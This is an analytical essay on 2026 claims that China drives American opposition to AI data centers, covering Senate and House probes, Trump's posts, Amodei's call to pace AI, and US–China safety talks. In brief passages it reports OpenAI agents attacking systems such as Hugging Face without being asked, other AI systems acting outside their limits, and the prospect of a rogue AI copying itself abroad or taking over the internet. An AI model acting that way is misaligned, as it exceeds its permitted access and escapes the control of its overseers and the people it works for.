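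Cotton also made the institute's case sound stronger than it was. He wrote that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the Singham network's ultimate paymaster, but the paymaster description came from the Delhi police's allegations about NewsClick, an Indian news site. He repeated the figure of more than $2 billion in foreign-funded giving without mentioning that it came largely from European foundations. He also cited the Sanders panel and fairly described Xue Lan and Zeng Yi as "Chinese government affiliates", but then pointed to Tsinghua's defense laboratories, although Xue studies public policy at the university.

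Cotton acknowledged that Americans "have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, and said Congress should pass sensible rules to protect communities. He also noted that prosecutors had not charged anyone in the network under FARA. He treated the lack of charges as a reason to investigate. It might be one, because FARA cases are hard to prove and a foreign agent would try to hide the relationship, but one would also expect no charges if Singham and his groups were acting on their own beliefs.

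### The grand jury and the subpoenas

In late June, reports emerged that a federal grand jury was investigating Singham. Prosecutors were looking for wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering in the hundreds of millions of dollars he had allegedly moved into the United States, according to *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office. They were also reportedly examining whether he had acted as an unregistered agent of China, according to The Daily Wire's *American Socialists' Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation*. Singham has said that he does not work for the Chinese Communist Party. Blanche authorised the investigation, but neither account traces it to Cotton's letter.

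Much of the money passed through a charitable fund at Goldman Sachs. The bank said that all of the fund's grants went to legal nonprofits, that the last one was in August 2023, and that it closed the account in early 2024. The payments therefore stopped more than two years before January 2026, when the network published its first known article on data centers. Singham could have used other channels since then, but prosecutors could win a fraud case over the Goldman money without showing that anyone paid for opposition to data centers.

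A FARA charge would be much more relevant, especially if the evidence included instructions from Chinese officials about AI. Grand juries work in secret, so the lack of news since the summer does not mean prosecutors have found nothing.

On July 21, six House Republicans led by Lance Gooden of Texas asked Blanche to look specifically at AI advocacy. In their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), they asked whether groups were properly disclosing money from adversarial governments, and whether any organisation that lobbies or campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. They relied on both of the institute's reports and on OpenAI's, but were more careful than Cotton, writing of "possible vulnerabilities" in disclosure law. Taken literally, the second question covers chipmakers and industry groups as well as opponents of data centers. The Justice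 Department could learn a lot by applying it evenly, because registration under FARA depends on who directs a group, whichever side the group takes.

Smith issued his subpoenas on the same day, after the three nonprofits refused his earlier requests. He demanded their communications with Singham about money and governance, similar communications with foreign officials and parties, and records of foreign donors who gave more than $5,000, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits After Their Refusal* (2026). The deadline was August 7.

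In the letters that accompanied the subpoenas, released by the House Ways and Means Committee (2026), Smith raised the reasonable question of whether Congress needed to close a gap in tax law. Singham had used a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants that another institution pays out. More than $22 million went from his fund to the People's Forum, more than $16 million to Tricontinental and about $1.1 million to BreakThrough News. Smith argued that no law had required anyone to reveal where the money came from. Singham is an American citizen, however, so a rule that applied only to foreign donors might not have covered him.

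Smith did not mention AI or data centers in any of the three letters. He also wrote that enforcing FARA is solely the Justice Department's responsibility. The Real News Network noted that the committee had made no specific accusation of lawbreaking. Smith was less restrained when he announced the subpoenas, first describing his investigation as one into "how" the Chinese Communist Party was using American nonprofits to sow chaos, but ending by saying that Americans deserved to know "whether" it had.

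Dorgan (2026) reported in *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* that BreakThrough News and the People's Forum had accused the committee of a McCarthy-era witch hunt. Their lawyers had compared Smith's inquiry with those of the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which questioned Americans about communist ties during the Cold War. Smith replied that HUAC had investigated people's beliefs, whereas he was examining finances.

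Yet Smith's main precedent against the nonprofits' First Amendment objections was *Barenblatt v. United States*. In that 1959 case, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a college teacher who had refused to tell HUAC whether he was a communist. The nonprofits relied on *Watkins v. United States*, a 1957 case in which the court overturned a conviction because HUAC had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. *Barenblatt* may well support Smith in court, but it does little to rebut the comparison.

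Smith's claim to be interested only in finances became harder to believe in October, when he threatened to question reporters, who are unlikely to know much about a donor's shell companies. On October 6 he warned BreakThrough News that he might summon individual journalists, including three he named, for questioning under oath if it kept refusing to hand over its records, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Rep. Jason Smith targets press as chair of Ways and Means Committee* (2026). He gave the outlet until October 20 and promised "more aggressive oversight actions" after that. In late November the tracker still listed no further step.

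The groups seem to have kept their tax exemptions too. AMAC, a conservative advocacy group for older Americans, complained in *Nonprofit Crackdown* around June that the People's Forum, CodePink and others still had their exemptions despite years of congressional pressure. AMAC also reported that the House Oversight Committee had voted in January to subpoena Singham himself, but he lives in Shanghai, where a House subpoena is hard to enforce.

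### Trump's posts of September 14

Trump broadened the accusation on September 14, writing that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a hoax, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

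Trump was answering the heads of American AI companies. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed with him. Elon Musk had also called for more government oversight. Earlier accusers had mostly attacked Sanders, Chinese academics and left-wing nonprofits, but Trump used similar language about calls from executives whose companies build data centers.

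Two of these men's companies, OpenAI and X, had supplied the best evidence for the original accusation. If Altman wanted to help China slow down American AI, OpenAI probably wouldn't have published a report on a Chinese campaign to do so. Altman also rejected the usual argument from competition with China. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, and he asked for the government's help with "international coordination", which is close to what Sanders had called for in April.

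In his posts, Trump claimed that limits on data centers would benefit China and alleged a conspiracy, but he did not identify the conspirators or say that China had organised them. The first claim has some basis, since a slowdown that bound only American companies could help Chinese ones catch up. But China was clearly not alone in welcoming such limits, as most Americans in several polls by then opposed having a data center nearby.

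Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but people who argue for rules that would hurt their own companies are usually more credible than those who argue against them. A more cynical explanation, which also doesn't involve Chinese influence, is that big AI companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump that people were too alarmed about AI, runs Nvidia, which sells chips for data centers.

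The president doesn't seem to oppose all control of AI. In the same posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The administration had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, and Bessent had discussed AI guardrails with China in May. Trump seems to object to limits that other people would impose on the industry.

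Trump may also have been worried about the economy. In another post he wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). AI construction accounted for a large part of economic growth in his second term, and stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower buildout.

### Effects on legislators and coalitions

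Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to ban AI systems that can surpass human cognition and to pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal framework, Common Dreams reported. Sanders also scheduled another discussion of AI's dangers for September 16, two days after Trump's posts. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had recently helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

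None of the three came from a Chinese institution. Sanders had called the first event to discuss international cooperation, and he meant the second to brief senators of both parties on what AI systems had begun to do. The change in guests therefore doesn't show that the attacks in April had deterred him from inviting Chinese scientists again. Bessent's original complaint about "foreign nationals" would also have applied to Hinton, who is British and Canadian.

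Several Republicans supported restrictions on data centers after the accusation had spread through their party. Roger Marshall backed local moratoriums in July, Greg Abbott froze projects in Texas in August, and Josh Hawley urged his party to pass a national moratorium after the midterms. In Utah, where Kevin O'Leary had accused two groups of being Chinese cells, the president of the state's Republican-controlled Senate raised concerns about O'Leary's data center, and O'Leary then agreed to shrink it to a quarter of its original size. These politicians had presumably heard the accusation and acted anyway. It may have kept others quiet, but there would be no record of that.

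The alliance against rapid AI development still reaches from Sanders to the populist right. Steve Bannon, who hosted Tegmark on his podcast on the day of the panel, fiercely opposes the Chinese Communist Party, so it would be hard to persuade his audience that he serves Beijing. Sanders is an easier target because Rick Crawford and other critics can cite his past sympathy for socialist governments. The accusation could split the coalition by making conservatives reluctant to appear beside Sanders, but Hawley's call for a moratorium suggests that this has not happened so far.

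Some Democrats accept part of the critics' case. Senators Mark Warner of Virginia and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania have argued that a moratorium would help China. Their argument is only about who would benefit, so they can make it without thinking that Sanders or anyone else is working for Beijing, and they may be right even if Cotton is wrong about who is behind the moratorium.

Some people who worry a great deal about China reject the larger accusation. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, where Rosen is also a fellow, thinks Chinese propaganda is a real problem but not the reason data centers are unpopular. Other China hawks have a political reason to agree with him. Republican voters who oppose a nearby data center far outnumber those who support one, so a Republican candidate who blamed the opposition on Beijing would insult many of his own voters. Even Owen, who praised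 the House inquiries in his Heritage Foundation article, wrote that officials must distinguish real local debate from messages from Beijing. He thought Chinese propaganda would not derail the administration's plans but could make them more expensive.

It is hard to tell from the midterms whether the accusation persuaded anyone. Before the vote, the Associated Press had described AI as a political liability for Trump, and Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff who is not a Sanders ally, accused the president of falling asleep at the wheel on AI. Democrats then won both chambers, but voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party, and the result would probably have been much the same if nobody had mentioned China and data centers.

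The clearest documented effects are on the three nonprofits, which have had to pay lawyers and whose journalists may face questioning. Those effects came from Smith's inquiry, which began before the panel. Robert Wright's warning that Americans of Chinese ancestry may become afraid to argue for regulation is still a prediction, but it deserves attention because people who censor themselves rarely say so. Researchers could test it by asking Chinese Americans.

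Democrats will take over the congressional investigations when they gain control of both chambers on January 3, 2027 (Jackson, 2026, *Subpoena Season Opens January 3*). Smith, Guthrie and Cotton will lose their chairmanships, and Smith's subpoenas will lapse with the old Congress unless the House or a court acts first. The new chairs could use the same powers to ask who pays for Build American AI. The grand jury does not depend on Congress, so it could still charge Singham under FARA.

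## Beijing's response to American calls for an AI slowdown

On September 14, China's foreign ministry criticised an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay had also provoked Trump, who wrote the same day that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Many of the accusers since April had assumed that Beijing wants Americans to hear arguments about AI safety because those arguments could slow the United States down. Amodei's essay was a test of that assumption because it asked the whole American industry to slow down.

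### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind over the summer. First, AI was advancing much faster, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want companies to stop training models.

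1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with attention to how anyone could verify compliance.

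Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. The next day he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

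The chip controls matter a great deal to how the plan looks from Beijing, because they could let American companies slow down and keep their lead without China agreeing to anything. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and work at half their usual pace for a year. Chinese companies at full pace would cut the lead to about six months. If a chip shortage held them to half pace as well, the lead would stay at about 12 months. Amodei said that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and Anthropic has written elsewhere that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

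### The reaction in Beijing

Within a day, a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial did not dismiss the danger of losing control of AI, but argued that excluding China would increase it.

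On Monday a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry's position is less certain. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". But an Associated Press story carried by ABC News connects the ministry's remarks that week to a separate dispute over distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs.

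The state newspaper Global Times also published a report in which three Chinese researchers criticised the plan. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while using restrictions on chips and models to slow it down. Xiao Qian, who works at the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan runs, questioned Amodei's motives, noting that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Five months earlier, critics of the Sanders panel had presented Xue as part of an effort to slow American AI, which Amodei was now proposing to do.

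Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu expected AI to match his programming skills within a year and was unhappy about it. But he made the same argument that American executives make about China, writing that other companies' models would develop even if he held up his company's work, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

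Trump saw the proposal as a conspiracy that pleased China, while Global Times saw it as a plan to contain China. Both suspicions could be partly right only if different parts of the plan helped different countries.

### A shared slowdown and a one-sided pause

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay is evidence against a simple version of the accusation, in which Beijing spreads fear of AI so that Americans will slow down. A government with that aim would probably have praised the essay or kept quiet about it. The evidence is weaker because the essay also called for chip controls, which Beijing would have attacked in any document. Beijing's reaction would be better evidence if a prominent American proposed that both countries slow down, without mentioning chips.

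Beijing could have denounced the essay to make it more attractive to Americans, but anyone who counts both praise and criticism from Beijing as signs of a plot is no longer testing the accusation.

Beijing may welcome a slowdown that doesn't bind China, even if it dislikes one that does. The American proposals differ a lot in whether they would bind China.

| Proposal | Effect on American companies | Effect on Chinese companies |
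|---|---|---|
| Local data center bans, or the national moratorium in the December 2025 coalition letter | Stops new construction | None directly |
| Sanders' moratorium bill | Stops new construction | Cuts off American AI hardware |
| Amodei's plan, before any agreement with China | Slows development | Tightens chip controls |
| The treaty Sanders asked for in May | Bans superintelligence | The same ban, if China signed and complied |

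Only the first row has a benefit for Beijing with no obvious drawback. That fits OpenAI's June finding that covert Chinese posts encouraged anger about electricity bills and data centers. OpenAI did not describe any posts in that campaign about AI causing human extinction. The Sanders panel belongs in the last row, with the proposals that would require the most from China.

American officials have said that China doesn't want to slow down. On September 8, Bessent said of an American pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank. Before he met Xi later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. China could still welcome a pause by America alone. But if both men are right about China, Beijing would have to be persuaded to accept the agreement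 Tegmark and Krueger described at the Capitol, under which both countries would stop.

### Wong and Fedasiuk on governance diplomacy

A more careful concern about the panel is China's influence over AI rules, which has little to do with slowing America down. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), political scientist Audrye Wong and American Enterprise Institute researcher Ryan Fedasiuk argue that China uses talks about AI rules to gain standing abroad and to shape those rules in its own favor. Fedasiuk is also the researcher who doubts that China made data centers unpopular. He and Wong mention the Sanders panel once, as a recent example of two experts involved in Beijing's governance work "touting China's contributions to AI safety and cooperation". That describes Xue better than Zeng, who spent most of his time on superintelligence.

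There is good evidence that China is trying to shape international AI governance. Beijing proposed a global AI governance initiative in 2023, a plan to help poorer countries build up their AI in 2024, and a global action plan in 2025. At a UN meeting a week after the panel, China's vice minister of science and technology promoted the country's role in shaping UN frameworks. The Chinese government did all this openly, so nobody has to infer its efforts from a pattern of shared aims.

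Beijing might also want AI rules to cover political content. A Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark for AI models has a "sensitive politics" category that covers territorial sovereignty and major national policies. A model that discussed Taiwan the way an American newspaper does would presumably score badly. If other countries adopted tests like this, American companies would have to censor their models or give up those markets, while Chinese companies would already comply.

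The evidence that China is succeeding is weaker. Wong and Fedasiuk say that Beijing has made progress in developing countries by talking about inclusiveness, and that cheap Chinese models could spread Chinese standards. But a country can use a Chinese model because it is cheap and still write its own rules. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", but say that it still helps Beijing's reputation.

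Their recommendation differs sharply from what Sanders' critics wanted. They think Washington should take part in international talks on AI and shape the results, because staying away would let China shape them instead. By that reasoning, an American doesn't help Beijing merely by discussing AI safety with Chinese experts.

Their fear came true in November, when Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi could then present himself to the other leaders as the responsible one without agreeing to any limit on Chinese AI.

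### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Sanders welcomed the plan for the first, the May summit at which Bessent announced the work on guardrails. Expectations for the next meeting, in Washington in late September, were low. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) said recent dealings between the two countries had produced little besides frustration. But it also listed incidents from that summer in which AI systems had acted outside their limits. One of the systems was Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so both governments had some reason to want a warning from the other.

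At the September meeting, the governments set up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, which was to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue seems to cover advanced AI in general, although its name suggests the systems Sanders wants to ban. Neither side agreed to slow AI development, and Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

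On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue would let the two countries share methods of testing models and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that a week later there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those details, the channel might not be much use in an emergency, when officials would have to decide quickly whether a warning was sincere.

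Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails". China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American chip curbs among the things that could upset relations.

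Chinese commentators mentioned those curbs more than any other obstacle in September. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on the most advanced AI would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the computers it runs on. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the incident hotline and repeated that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control while each tried to keep its technology from the other, so combining the two isn't hopeless, but it gives Beijing a reason to suspect that any agreement is meant to preserve an American lead.

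The administration has done part of what Sanders asked for in May. Its plan to share testing methods is a version of his request that scientists exchange technical information. The rule about military decisions is close to a "redline", though it limits how people use AI rather than what AI itself may do. The administration has made no visible progress towards a treaty. Nothing suggests that Sanders influenced any of this, and the summer's incidents are a likelier cause.

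### Scientists who talk to each other

The talks make it harder to treat contact with Chinese experts as suspect in itself. Bessent objected to Sanders' foreign guests in April, but by November he was planning to exchange advice on testing with the Chinese government. Some exchanges are probably easier for scientists than for officials, because scientists can discuss a technical problem without committing their governments to anything.

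In October, a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed its staff on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

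People from Beijing and staff of a leading American laboratory privately discussed, among other subjects, coordinated international efforts to slow the development of more powerful AI. Critics of the Sanders panel could object more strongly to this visit because of those private talks. But the Americans seem to have been at least as keen to discuss a slowdown. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, said they particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Krueger had complained in April that Washington never asked Beijing the first question.

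OpenAI was also unlikely to be fooled. Four months before the visit, it had exposed a covert Chinese campaign against the data centers it needs, so its staff had some idea of what an influence operation looks like. Concordia visited under its own name and told reporters what it had discussed. But its staff, like Zeng, presumably depend on the authorities' tolerance.

### China's own safety debate

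The chance of a mutual slowdown depends partly on what Chinese officials fear. In the Straits Times article *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and Western to many people in China, who tend to trust the government's power to control technology. If an AI went rogue, Beijing could respond by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Those measures might stop a system running in one building, but probably not one that had already copied itself abroad.

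Channing Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans argue about safety and speed, while Chinese officials mostly argue about speed and the Party's control over information and society. Lee wrote the paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Her main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September. Chen listed six kinds of risk, beginning with political ones, such as a convincing fake of a senior leader that spreads quickly and causes unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not a slowdown.

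Other parts of the government want AI adopted quickly. An official initiative aims for AI agents and similar tools to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Some researchers in China worry about losing control of AI, including at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has defined "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. Lee thinks these researchers have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. She also found little sign that the Chinese military wants restraint.

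If she is right, only a minority in the Chinese system shares the fear of extinction that Sanders' panel discussed, and Beijing is unlikely to have invented that fear for foreign audiences. It would also mean that Xue and Zeng can't tell Americans much about what the security ministry would accept.

In November, however, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's main readers are Party officials, so the essay is unlikely to have been written to lure Americans into a slowdown. But it came out days before the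 Shenzhen summit, so Beijing may also have wanted foreign governments to notice it.

The essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's view. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing AI that improves itself, which could set off such an explosion. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

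In *How China became climate-pilled*, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers will act on AI safety when they see it as a domestic priority and not as a foreign demand. He compares AI safety to climate change, which he thinks they began to take seriously in the late 2000s. On that view, a warning in *Qiushi* could do more to make China cautious than anything Amodei writes, particularly when Amodei asks for chip controls in the same essay. Chinese scientists who already worry about superintelligence could also matter, because they can argue for caution at home without sounding like Americans.
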